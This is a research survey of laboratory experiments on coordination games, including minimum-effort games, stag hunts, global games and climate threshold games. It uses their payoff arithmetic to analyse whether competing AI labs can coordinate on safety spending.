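Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) reported the first experiment with this game in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, which is still the standard reference. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University played in groups of 14 to 16 and could not talk to each other. In each round, everyone chose a whole number from 1 to 7, and the experimenters then announced the lowest. Each player earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number, minus $0.10 times their own number.

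| Own choice | Lowest choice among the others is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **4** | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **1** | $0.70 | $0.70 | $0.70 |

If all players choose 7, each earns $1.30 (1.40 − 0.70 + 0.60), and if all choose 1, each earns $0.70. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns $0.10. The game has seven Nash equilibria, one for each number that all players could choose together. A player who goes higher than the rest pays for extra effort that doesn't raise the minimum, and one who goes lower loses more from the fall in the minimum than they save on effort. All players prefer the equilibrium in which everyone chooses 7.

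Wang (2025), in *Coordination*, a set of lecture slides, gives the choices of the 107 people in the seven sessions round by round. Two counts in the slides are evidently misprints, since their rounds would otherwise not add up to 107. With those put right, the choices were:

| Round | Chose 7 | Chose 4 to 6 | Chose 2 or 3 | Chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 62 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 13 | 58 | 31 | 5 |
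| 3 | 9 | 41 | 42 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 48 | 25 |
| 5 | 4 | 18 | 48 | 37 |
| 6 | 4 | 9 | 44 | 50 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 47 | 47 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 30 | 70 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 30 | 72 |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 19 | 77 |

Most players chose fairly high numbers in the first round. Only two of the 107 chose 1, but they were in different sessions, so the minimum was 1 in two of the seven groups. It was 2 in two other groups, 3 in one and 4 in two. From the fourth round on, the minimum was 1 in all seven groups, according to Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*. By the tenth round, 72 percent of the players chose 1.

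Neither of Harsanyi and Selten's criteria predicts this path, in which players began closer to all-7 and ended at all-1. Payoff dominance selects all-7, which matches 31 percent of first choices, and risk dominance selects all-1, which matches 2 percent.

The players evidently understood their incentives but lacked confidence in the roughly fifteen other people in their group. To test whether they understood the game, the experimenters had 91 of them play five rounds in which effort cost nothing, so choosing 7 could never lose a player money. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford 1991) reports that 84 percent chose 7 immediately and 96 percent did by the fifth round. Even then, about four people held back, and each of them could keep a whole group's minimum down. When the experimenters restored the cost of effort, 37 percent chose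 1 in the first round and 84 percent did within five rounds.

Some of them then played the original game in pairs. Of the 31 who stayed with the same partner throughout (one group had three members), 13 chose 7 in the first round and 8 chose 1. Within seven rounds, 90 percent were choosing 7. By Weber's count, 12 of the 14 fixed pairs reached the efficient equilibrium, even though their members had just been through two collapses in a large group. Players who chose 7 first often waited a couple of rounds for their partner to follow.

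Another 30 people got a new partner every round. In the first round, eleven chose the highest effort, 7, and seven chose the lowest, 1. Their later choices showed no clear trend, so a small group was not enough by itself to produce coordination. In a fixed pair, a player can take a loss in one round to show the other what to choose in the next, but there is little reason to do this when the partner is about to change.

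### Why one more player matters

In the 1990 game, a player who raises their choice by one step spends $0.10 and gets back $0.20 if everyone else chooses at least that high, so the step pays on average if the chance of that is above 50 percent. A single partner therefore has to be 50 percent likely to choose that high, but if there are 14 others choosing independently, each has to be about 95 percent likely to, because 0.95 to the power 14 is about 0.5. *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2015) gives the general formula. If F is the chance that one other player chooses at least a given effort, the chance that all n − 1 others do is F to the power n − 1.

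The same arithmetic applies when the stag hunts between two labs are extended to more labs. In the hardest of them, a lab had to be 87 percent sure that its rival would invest. If it has five rivals, and the outcome is spoiled when any one of them fails to invest, each must be about 97 percent likely to invest. If each were only 87 percent likely, all five would invest about half the time.

| Number of labs | Reliability needed of each rival if the critical belief is 28% | If it is 50% | If it is 87% |
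|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 50% | 87% |
| 3 | 53% | 71% | 93% |
| 6 | 78% | 87% | 97% |
| 10 | 87% | 93% | 98% |
| 15 | 91% | 95% | 99% |

These figures assume that rivals decide independently. If five rivals always made the same choice, because they watched the same regulator or the same market, 87 percent would be enough for the whole group. Labs' choices are probably somewhere between independent and identical, so anything that makes them more correlated makes coordination easier, even if no single lab becomes more trustworthy.

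People seem to take little account of group size when they first play the game. In the experiments that Wang tabulates, 36 percent of players in pairs started at 7, as did 39 percent in groups of six and 31 percent in groups of 14 to 16. The median first choice was 4 or 5 at every size. Wang suggests that players may imagine one typical opponent and assume that everyone else in the group will act like that person. But if each of six people has a 39 percent chance of choosing 7, all six will choose it only about once in 280 tries. Larger groups therefore start with lower minimums even though their members make similar first choices.

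After five rounds the differences are stark. Weber pooled experiments that used versions of the 1990 game:

| Players | Groups | Minimum of 7 in round 5 | Minimum of 1 in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (fixed pairs) | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The steepest drop is between two players and three, which matters for an industry with only a few leading labs. But few groups were tested, and three players can do much better in other versions of the game. Wang describes an experiment by Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser with two choices, X and Y. Each player earned 90 if all three chose Y, 80 if all chose X, and 10 for choosing Y when anyone else chose X. Seven of eight fixed groups settled on Y.

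The experimenters then seated eight people in a circle, and each played the same game with the neighbor on either side. About half began with Y, but by the twentieth round nobody chose it. When a player's neighbors had made different choices, the player chose X next 64 percent of the time, which made the next person along warier of choosing Y. Although each player faced only two others, coordination on Y broke down as it does in a large group. Similarly, a lab that watches only its two closest competitors may still be affected by a race that began among companies it hardly competes with.

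### How a group slides to the bottom

A larger group is more likely to include someone who chooses a low number, which explains why large groups start low but not why their minimum keeps falling. A group whose minimum is 4 could stay there, since everyone choosing 4 is also an equilibrium. Crawford attributes the fall to players learning from the same announcements but interpreting them differently.

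In this account, each player above the announced minimum moves toward it in the next round, and most stop at or above it. But everyone's estimate of what the others will do includes some error, and occasionally a player who expects a further fall goes below the old minimum, which is enough to lower it for the whole group. If 14 players are above the minimum and each has a 5 percent chance of undershooting it, the minimum falls 51 percent of the time. At 8 percent each, it falls 69 percent of the time, the same share as in the first run of the 1990 game, where it fell in 9 of the 13 rounds in which it still could.

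The minimum rises only if every player at that level moves up in the same round and nobody else drops to it or lower. In the large groups this happened once in 102 rounds, and the minimum rose by one step. Errors shrink as players gain experience, so a group could in principle settle above the lowest effort level, but in the large groups the minimum fell faster than the errors shrank. In a fixed pair, a player at the minimum knows that they may be the one holding it down, so they have a reason to move up.

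Crawford also points out that a player who lowers their effort can end up ahead of the others, despite earning less than before. If everyone is at 7 and one player drops to 6, that player's earnings fall from $1.30 to $1.20, while everyone else's fall to $1.10. People who care only about their own earnings have no reason to do this, but a lab might if its investors judge it against its rivals.

According to Crawford, the slide depends on the rule that the lowest choice counts. In a companion experiment, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil paid groups of nine according to the group's median choice and penalized players for being far from it. In 27 runs totaling 195 rounds, the median never moved from its starting point, which was usually below the best outcome. A few pessimists can't move a median, and undershooting by some players cancels overshooting by others. Devetag and Ortmann warn against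 reading too much into the comparison, because penalties for large deviations were also much heavier in the median game. That difference makes it hard to isolate the effect of replacing the lowest choice with the median.

### The cost of effort, and a dispute about how common failure is

The cost of effort can determine the outcome even when the equilibria stay the same. In *An experimental study of costly coordination*, Goeree and Holt (2005) had students choose any effort between 110 and 170, with a new partner in each of ten rounds. Each student earned one cent per unit of the lower effort in the pair, minus the cost of their own effort. Each unit of effort cost a quarter of a cent in three sessions and three-quarters of a cent in three others.

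Any effort level is an equilibrium at either cost if both players choose it, but the cost changes how confident a player must be that their partner will match an increase. An extra unit of effort is worthwhile if the partner is more than 25 percent likely to match it in the low-cost version, and more than 75 percent likely in the high-cost version. Average efforts began near the middle of the range in both versions, but by the fifth round they were clearly higher in the low-cost version.

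Goeree and Holt divide the cost of a unit of effort by the benefit it brings each player when everyone matches it, then multiply by the number of players. Their theory favors the highest effort when the product is below 1 and the lowest when it is above 1. This rule comes from a function that counts one player's benefit but every player's cost. In the 1990 experiment, the product was 7 to 8 in the large groups and 0 when effort cost nothing. It was exactly 1 in pairs, where players with changing partners showed no trend. Dong and colleagues conclude that experiments tend to support the rule. Players in their own version, which had a high cost relative to the benefit, also fell to the lowest effort.

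It is only a rough guide, since it ignores what players can teach each other over time. Fixed pairs with a product of 1 usually reached the highest effort level, and so did 18 percent of the groups of three, whose product was 1.5. By this guide, with three labs, an extra dollar of safety spending would have to bring each lab more than three dollars when all the labs spend it, and with six labs, more than six dollars.

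Researchers disagree about how far these results apply outside the laboratory. In a 2003 textbook on behavioral game theory, the economist Colin Camerer listed "Coordination failure is common" among the basic conclusions of this research. Devetag and Ortmann replied that failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They accept the 1990 result, which several other teams reproduced with groups of 6 to 14, but argue that the best-known experiments made coordination unusually hard and that results improve when the design changes. Coordination improved when Brandts and Cooper raised the payoff from the efficient equilibrium. Berninghaus and Ehrhart gave players more rounds with less money at stake in each, so that trying a high number risked little money, and efforts rose, though not to the maximum. When van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin offered 101 levels of effort instead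 of seven and doubled the number of rounds, choices rose gradually.

Devetag and Ortmann based their "exception" on judgment rather than a count, and they say that nobody could yet pool the experiments statistically, partly because researchers tended to change several features at once. Camerer's verdict is plainly wrong for fixed pairs, but it holds very well for groups of eight or more that play the 1990 game without talking. All 14 such groups in Weber's table had a minimum of 1 by the fifth round. Weber adds that large firms and communities do coordinate, and argues that many do so by starting small and growing slowly.

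The leading AI labs resemble Devetag and Ortmann's easier cases in that they are few, deal with each other for years, and can change their safety spending in small steps. They differ mainly in cost. Months of delay may be very expensive for a lab, and high costs hurt coordination even between two players.

### Whether lab safety depends on the least careful lab

The minimum-effort game fits harms that one careless lab can impose on everybody. If a lab loses control of a system that can copy itself across the internet, or releases a model that helps people make a biological weapon, other labs' precautions with their own models don't undo the damage. Polborn's model has this form, and so does Fudenberg and Koh's in its treatment of pacing.

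Other harms add up across labs. If each of six labs has its own small chance of causing a serious accident, five of them can remove about five-sixths of the danger by being careful, whatever the sixth does. Gan's model works roughly this way. Published safety research is different because one good method can protect every company that adopts it, so the best effort may matter more than the lowest or the average.

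Judging by the 1990 payoffs, labs would not find it easier to coordinate if safety depended on their average effort, even though one laggard could no longer ruin everything. If the payoffs depended on the average choice in a group of six, a player who went up one step would raise the average by a sixth of a step, gaining about 3 cents at a cost of 10 cents. Choosing 1 would therefore be best whatever the others did, although everyone would earn $1.30 if all chose 7 and only $0.70 if all chose 1. This is a six-player prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not solve it. When the lowest effort counts, by contrast, a lab that trusts its rivals to be careful has a selfish reason to be careful too.

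Real labs also face a temptation that the minimum-effort game leaves out, because skimping on safety may win them their rivals' customers. In the game, a player who drops from 7 to 1 while the others stay at 7 loses $0.60 and gains nothing at their expense. In the two-lab stag hunt with the 87 percent threshold, a lab that skimped while its rival invested lost only 0.2 out of 5. For labs in that position, the minimum-effort experiments probably make restraint look more secure than it is.

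The number of players also depends on the harm. If only the most capable systems could cause a catastrophe, the players are the few companies that can build them, perhaps OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and one or two others. If somewhat weaker models also pose the danger, the players include every developer that has reached that level, in China as well as the United States, and their number grows as the technology spreads. A group of three or four can thus become a group of ten even if the original members' attitudes don't change. With a critical belief of 50 percent, each lab would need every rival to be 71 percent reliable in a group of three, and 93 percent reliable in a group of ten.

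Governments could reduce the number of players. If American regulators held every American lab to one standard, and Chinese regulators did the same in China, the game might have only two players. The relevant results would then be those for pairs, who did well only when the same two partners played together repeatedly.

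## Payoffs and strategic uncertainty: the two-player stag hunt experiments

Group size can't explain why some pairs of players coordinate and others fail, so the explanation must lie in the payoffs and in what each player expects of the other. Economists have studied both with two-player stag hunts, which students usually play for money, without talking and with a new partner in every round. In these games, the efficient choice, like investing in safety, pays best if both players make it. The payoff from the safe choice, like skimping on safety, depends less on what the partner does.

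### The first experiments

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1990), in *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, added a third option to a stag hunt. If both players picked it, they did well, in some versions better than in either equilibrium, but each could have earned more by switching to another option, whatever the partner did. Few people picked it. Play generally settled on one of the two equilibria, though not always the efficient one. Surprisingly, the experimenters could influence which equilibrium players reached by changing what the other two options earned against the third.

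In a working paper on the same experiment, Ross, Cooper and colleagues (1987) suggested that players start by allowing that their partner may cooperate even when doing so is against the partner's own interest. Crawford's survey *Theory and experiment in the analysis of strategic interaction* supports this. It reports that people avoid choices that go against their own interest more than 90 percent of the time, but assume that others will avoid them only 20 to 80 percent of the time.

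An unlikely choice can matter a great deal in the two-lab stag hunt with the 87 percent threshold. Suppose each lab could also shut down, earning nothing and leaving the whole market of 10 to its rival. Neither lab would gain by shutting down. But if B did, A would expect 10 by investing and only 6 by skimping, because skimping carries a 40 percent chance of ruin. If A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B will shut down, it should invest once it is about 51 percent sure that B will invest, rather than 87 percent.

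The same economists used a plain stag hunt in *Communication in coordination games* (1992). Two players who made the efficient choice earned 1,000 points each, one who made it alone earned nothing, and the safe choice always earned 800, so the critical belief was 80 percent. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined the results with those of two later teams that ran the same game. Of the 80 players, none of whom could communicate beforehand, 41 percent made the efficient choice in the first round and 13 percent in the eighth. When both players could send messages, pairs in the 1992 study always reached the efficient equilibrium.

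### Same critical belief, different stakes

In 2001, Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck published an experiment with three stag hunts that all had a critical belief of 80 percent but differed in how much a player lost by making the wrong choice. For each game they recruited eight groups of eight people, who played 75 rounds with partners drawn at random from their group. Each player earned 45 if both made the efficient choice, and a player who made it alone earned nothing.

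| Safe choice alone | Both safe | Cost of the efficient choice at even odds | Made the efficient choice in round 1 | In round 8 | Range across groups in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 15 | 53% | 31% | 0 to 75% |
| 40 | 20 | 7.5 | 70% | 55% | 13 to 88% |
| 42 | 12 | 4.5 | 75% | 71% | 38 to 100% |

The percentages come from Dal Bó and colleagues, and the last row includes 64 people who played an equivalent game in a later experiment. The third column shows how much a player loses on average by making the efficient choice when the partner is equally likely to make either choice. In all three games, a player who is less than 80 percent sure that the partner will make the efficient choice should make the safe one, but has much less to gain from it in the third game. As Devetag and Ortmann note, play settled faster when the gain from the best response was larger. Since few players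 were 80 percent sure of their partners, players in the games that settled faster mostly gave up on the efficient choice sooner.

Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen disputed this reading in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*. In the first of the three games, the safe choice earned 35 or 40, so its payoff depended little on the partner. In the third, it earned 12 or 42 depending on the partner, so it was risky too. Battalio and colleagues had therefore changed both the gain from the best response and the relative riskiness of the two choices. When Dubois and colleagues held relative riskiness constant, a larger gain from the best response had no effect on how often people made each choice. When they held that gain constant and made the safe choice relatively safer, many more people chose it.

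Both accounts imply that two stag hunts can have the same critical belief, meaning they require the same confidence in a partner, and still produce efficient choices at very different rates.

### Sixteen stag hunts at once

The most systematic evidence comes from a new experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues. They had 70 students at Brown University play 16 stag hunts in each of 15 rounds, with a different partner every round. In all 16 games, two players earned 90 points each if both made the efficient choice and 60 each if both made the safe one. The games differed in what each player earned when one made the efficient choice and the other made the safe one. At the end, the experimenters picked one game from one round and paid each student 35 cents a point for it.

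The table gives the share of students who made the efficient choice in the last round, with the critical belief in brackets:

| Payoff for the safe choice alone | Efficient choice alone earns 40 | Earns 30 | Earns 20 | Earns 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **85** | 50% (80%) | 21% (86%) | 11% (89%) | 9% (91%) |
| **65** | 84% (44%) | 36% (55%) | 20% (62%) | 10% (67%) |
| **45** | 96% (31%) | 80% (40%) | 40% (47%) | 19% (53%) |
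| **25** | 97% (24%) | 96% (32%) | 91% (38%) | 57% (43%) |

The efficient choice is risk-dominant when the critical belief is below 50 percent, which was true of eight games. By the last round, most students made the efficient choice in seven of those eight games and in none of the others. Risk dominance predicted the majority's choice well, but not what a given group would do. In the game with a critical belief of 43 percent, more than 90 percent of one group ended up making the efficient choice, while less than 20 percent of another did.

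The students' first choices explain much of what happened later. In 13 of the 16 games, the share making the efficient choice rose over the 15 rounds if it had started above the critical belief and fell if it had started below. In the other three, it started above and still fell. When the critical belief was 40 percent, 74 percent of students began with the efficient choice and 80 percent ended with it. When the critical belief was 86 percent, 51 percent began with the efficient choice, far too few to make it worthwhile, and 21 percent ended with it.

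Efficient play also did not rise steadily as the critical belief fell. Above 50 percent, a lower critical belief made little difference on average. Below 50 percent, each further reduction made the efficient choice considerably more common. In the clearest departure from this pattern, half the students made the efficient choice in the last round of the game with a critical belief of 80 percent, compared with 10 percent in the game with a critical belief of 67 percent. A player whose partner made the safe choice lost 20 points by not doing the same in the first game, and 50 in the second. Players evidently considered the size of the possible loss as well as the odds.

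They might also have disliked gambling. To check, Dal Bó and colleagues had another 70 students play for a chance of winning $35, so that 60 points meant a 60 percent chance. In theory, this removes any reason to prefer a steady number of points to a risky one with the same average. By the last round, the two groups did not differ significantly in any of the 16 games. However, Oliver Kirchkamp, Jörg Oechssler and Andis Sofianos have since reported that the method fails to make people neutral toward risk in two standard tests, which weakens the check.

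### What earlier experiments add

Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled eight earlier experiments, in which 970 people played stag hunts with changing partners and no communication. Grouping equivalent games together gives these rates:

| Critical belief | Different games | Made the efficient choice in round 1 | In round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 1 | 52% | 0% |
| 80% | 5 | 41 to 75% | 13 to 71% |
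| 75% | 3 | 47 to 60% | 0 to 56% |
| 67 to 69% | 2 | 73 and 90% | 53 and 90% |
| 50% | 1 | 69% | 90% |
| 33% | 2 | 90 and 91% | 96 and 100% |

Efficient play again became more common as the critical belief fell, but with much more variation. Some groups coordinated perfectly on the efficient equilibrium even though it was not risk-dominant. Most games had critical beliefs between 67 and 80 percent, so the pooled data include few observations at low or high critical beliefs. For example, only ten people played the game in which 90 percent made the efficient choice at a critical belief of 67 percent.

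At intermediate critical beliefs, people in the earlier experiments made the efficient choice more often than the Brown students did, probably because the earlier participants played one game at a time. When Dal Bó and colleagues had new students play only the game with a critical belief of 62 percent, efficient choices became more common with experience and reached a high level. When the same game was one of 16, efficient choices fell to 20 percent. Students who played a single game with five choices behaved much like those who had two, so the number of options doesn't seem to explain the difference. But in the 16-game version, students were more likely to begin with the efficient choice when the neighboring games on the screen favored it. How people play one game thus depends partly on what else they are playing, and AI labs also compete for staff, chips and government contracts while they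 decide how careful to be.

Varying the payoffs can also help players coordinate on the efficient outcome. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio in which groups of eight played 75 rounds of a stag hunt. The safe payoff changed every round, so the critical belief could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. When it was above half, players made the efficient choice 65 percent of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90 percent of the time in the last ten. Because the game kept changing, they could not simply repeat the previous round's outcome, and they seem to have adopted a general rule of going for the better outcome. They also knew that they would meet the same seven people repeatedly.

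Keeping the same partner helps in the stag hunt too, starting in the first round. In an experiment by Clark and Sefton, 60 percent of players who would keep the same partner began with the efficient choice, compared with 30 percent of those who would change partners.

### When each lab makes its own estimate of the danger

Players in most of these experiments knew the payoffs exactly and knew that their partners did too. Each lab, however, has to make its own estimate of the danger of skimping on safety, and these estimates will differ. As the two-lab example showed, even slight differences can rule out every equilibrium but the risk-dominant one. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proved this in 1993 and called such games global games.

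In that example, p2 (the danger when both labs skimp) was always 0.1 higher than p1 (the danger when only one does), and the labs switched from skimping to investing at an estimated p1 of 0.5. A shorter argument gives the same cutoff without the chain of ever higher estimates:

1. A lab skimps at very low estimates and invests at very high ones (above about 0.83), whatever its rival does. Somewhere in between is a cutoff at which it switches from skimping to investing. Since the labs are alike, they have the same cutoff.
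2. A lab whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether its rival's is higher or lower. If nothing else makes one more likely, it must put a 50 percent chance on the rival investing.
3. At the cutoff, investing and skimping must be equally good, so the critical belief there must also be 50 percent. A lab gains 8p1 − 3 by investing if its rival invests, and loses 2.5 − 3p1 if its rival skimps. The two are equal when p1 is 0.5.

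Making the labs' estimates more accurate doesn't move the cutoff. But if both labs saw the same published figure, neither would have to guess the other's estimate, and both equilibria would return. A public estimate of 0.45 would allow mutual investment, which private estimates of 0.45 rule out, and a public estimate of 0.55 would likewise allow mutual skimping. Shared uncertainty about where danger begins is a different problem, which researchers have studied with games about climate change.

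Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested the theory in 2004 with groups of 15. Each person chose between a sure payment and a risky option that paid only if enough others chose it. The risky option's value varied between situations. In some sessions everyone saw the true value, and in others each person saw a slightly different estimate. Most players used cutoffs, as the theory assumes, but the type of information made little difference. Groups with private estimates came closer to the theory's cutoff. Groups with public information took the risk somewhat more often, which moved them toward the efficient equilibrium, and they were about as predictable as the groups with private estimates. This suggests labs would gain a little by publishing their estimates of the danger, and that the extra equilibrium would do less harm than the theory allows.

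In 2009 the same three economists proposed a way to measure strategic uncertainty directly. They offered people a series of choices between a sure amount, which rose in steps, and €15 that they would receive only if a given fraction of their group also turned down the sure amount. The sure amount at which a person switches to taking it shows how much the chance of coordination is worth to them. Someone who switches at €9, for example, acts as if coordination were 60 percent likely, if they are risk-neutral. The economists also offered lotteries with known odds, to separate doubt about other people from dislike of risk. Although the games had several equilibria, the group's overall behavior was fairly predictable, and a global-game model with estimated parameters described it well.

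### Lowering an 87 percent threshold

All of this evidence suggests that a critical belief of 87 percent is unfavorable to coordination. The closest match to the two-lab stag hunt is the Brown game with a critical belief of 86 percent. If the other player is equally likely to make either choice, making the efficient choice in that game lowers a player's expected payoff by 14 percent of the best joint payoff. Investing lowers a lab's by 11 percent. In the last round of the Brown game, 21 percent of players made the efficient choice. At that rate, two players matched at random would both make it less than 5 percent of the time. Labs would probably coordinate more often because they face the same rivals for years.

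In general, the critical belief is (P − S) divided by (R − T) + (P − S), which for the two labs is 1.3/1.5. Because R − T is only 0.2, even a modest cut in the reward for skimping alone changes the result substantially:

| Change to the labs' payoffs | Critical belief |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Skimping alone earns 0.5 less | 65% |
| Investing alone earns 0.5 more | 80% |
| Skimping alone earns 1 less | 52% |
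| Investing alone earns 1 more | 60% |
| Both payoffs change by 1 | 20% |

The experiment at Brown suggests that it is better to protect the lab that invests alone than to reduce the reward for skimping alone, although this formula implies the opposite. In the game with a critical belief of 86 percent, taking 20 points from a player who made the safe choice alone lowered the critical belief to 55 percent but raised efficient play only from 21 to 36 percent. Giving 10 points to a player who made the efficient choice alone lowered the critical belief only to 80 percent, yet half the students then made the efficient choice.

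The eight earlier experiments don't settle the matter. In the pooled data, changing the payoff for the safe choice alone had the larger effect per point, relative to the gap between the two equilibria, but the experiments differed in many other ways and included some very large losses for players who made the efficient choice alone. The case for combining the two remedies is stronger than the case for either one, because together they bring the critical belief well below 50 percent, where the Brown students responded most.

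A rule delaying the sale of any model that had not passed safety tests would reduce the reward for skimping on safety while a rival invests. A lab that invests alone would lose less if it could quickly see that its rival had not followed and speed up again, as the leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With monthly checks, for instance, it might lose about a month's lead by going first.

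## Unknown danger thresholds: the climate experiments

Nobody knows how capable AI must become, or how neglected safety must be, before a disaster becomes likely. Climate negotiators face a similar problem, since warming beyond some unknown point could cause abrupt and irreversible damage. Researchers have studied the climate problem with games in which a group must raise enough money to prevent a loss to every member.

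### Raising money to avert a shared loss

Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the original experiment, the collective-risk game, in 2008. Each of six players received €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change and the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, the chance of losing everything they had left was 90 percent for some groups, 50 percent for others and 10 percent for the rest.

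*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that most groups failed. Even at a 90 percent risk, only about half succeeded, compared with one in ten at 50 percent and none at 10 percent.

Each player's equal share of the target is €20. Suppose the other five players have put in their €100. A player who adds the last €20 keeps €20 for certain. A player who adds nothing keeps €40 if the loss doesn't happen, which is worth €4 on average at a 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. Paying is therefore clearly better only at 90 percent. At 10 percent, everyone does best on average if nobody pays, so reaching the target wasn't worthwhile for those groups.

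The 90 percent version is a coordination game because everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, since no player can raise €120 alone. A player choosing between giving €20 and giving nothing has to be only 11 percent sure that the others will raise their €100, far less sure than in most of the stag hunts. Half the groups still failed, probably in part because they also had to settle who would pay. Any division of the €120 is an equilibrium as long as nobody gives more than €36, so each player could hope that someone else would give extra.

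### What one more chip is worth

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked what happens when players don't know how large the loss would be, or how much they must contribute to avoid it. Their games had ten players, each of whom could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every player, including the contributor. Without the threatened loss, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, because contributing a €0.10 chip returned only €0.05 to the contributor but €0.50 to the group as a whole.

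The experimenters then added a catastrophe: every player lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. This turned the dilemma into a coordination game with two equilibria. In one, all ten players give 15 chips and each ends up with €12.50. A player who held back one chip would save €1, and one who held back all 15 would save €6, but either choice would trigger the €15 loss. In the other equilibrium, everyone gives nothing and each player ends up with a net loss of €4.

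Groups behaved the same whether or not they knew how large the loss would be. This makes sense, because a player who expects to lose €15 on average has the same reason to supply the decisive chip as one who is sure of losing €15. But cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range W chips wide, and the group's total is already inside that range. One more chip has a 1/W chance of preventing the catastrophe. The player who gives it gains an average of €15/W, plus the usual €0.05, but the chip costs €1. Giving it is therefore profitable only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips (15 divided by 0.95).

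Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that dividing line by adding three narrower ranges, all centered on 150. Ten groups played each version:

| Threshold | Return to the giver on the last €1 chip | Average group contribution | Groups sure to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
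|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known | €15.05 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77.2 | None | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145 to 155 version each had a 30 to 80 percent chance of escaping. In the three wider versions, only one of the 30 groups had any chance, and it was 7 percent. The large drop in contributions came between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, where the theory had predicted it.

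Players with a wide range still had good reason to want everyone to contribute. In the widest version, a €1 chip was worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the player who gave it. If all ten players had given all their chips, each would have finished with €10, compared with a loss of €4 if nobody gave any. The game was a prisoner's dilemma again, although the catastrophe was just as bad as before.

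Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. As the range of possible thresholds widened, the average pledge rose slightly, from 14.7 chips to 15.8, while the average contribution fell from 15.1 to 7.7. With a known threshold, 71 percent of players said they had pledged mainly to signal what they would give or to build trust. With the widest range, 66 percent said they had mainly wanted to get others to contribute. Players felt most betrayed in the 140 to 160 version, just past the dividing line, perhaps because those facing the widest range had expected little of each other from the start.

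Barrett and Dannenberg also checked whether uncertainty had simply made people too hopeful, and it apparently hadn't. Players' average guess for the threshold was about 150 in every version, and those who disliked risk contributed neither more nor less than the others.

### Repeated play and unknown odds

Those groups contributed only once, so nobody could respond to what the others actually gave. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) used ten rounds and groups of six, as Milinski had. If a group missed the threshold, its members lost 90 percent of their remaining money for certain. Players could also propose a target before the first and sixth rounds. With a known threshold of €120, all ten groups succeeded, compared with half of Milinski's. The proposals and the certainty of the loss could each have helped.

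In a second version, the threshold was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240. In a third, players knew these 13 possible values but not the odds. A student who didn't know the purpose had distributed 52 balls among the values however they liked, and a ball drawn at the end set the threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) repeated the first two versions in Australia, using dollars and allowing any whole-dollar threshold. It also added two versions in which the range unexpectedly narrowed halfway through.

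| Experiment | What players knew about the threshold | Average raised | Groups that raised at least 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dannenberg and colleagues | Exactly 120 | €121.2 | 10 of 10 |
| | 0 to 240, known odds | €101.4 | 2 of 10 |
| | 0 to 240, unknown odds | €83.0 | None |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | Exactly 120 | $119.0 | 9 of 10 |
| | 0 to 240, known odds | $101.4 | 3 of 10 |
| | Narrowed to 84 to 156 in round 6 | $109.4 | 4 of 10 |
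| | Narrowed to 108 to 132 in round 6 | $124.2 | 7 of 10 |

Groups in both experiments did worse when the threshold was unknown, but the effect was smaller than in the one-round games. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that groups that knew only the full range of possible thresholds still had about a 42 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's groups had almost none. Some of the fall in contributions was also sensible. When the odds were known in Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment, a group's best option was to raise €100 and accept a 54 percent risk of catastrophe, because full safety would have taken all its money. Groups raised close to €100 on average, although players who cared only about their own earnings would have stopped at €40 or less.

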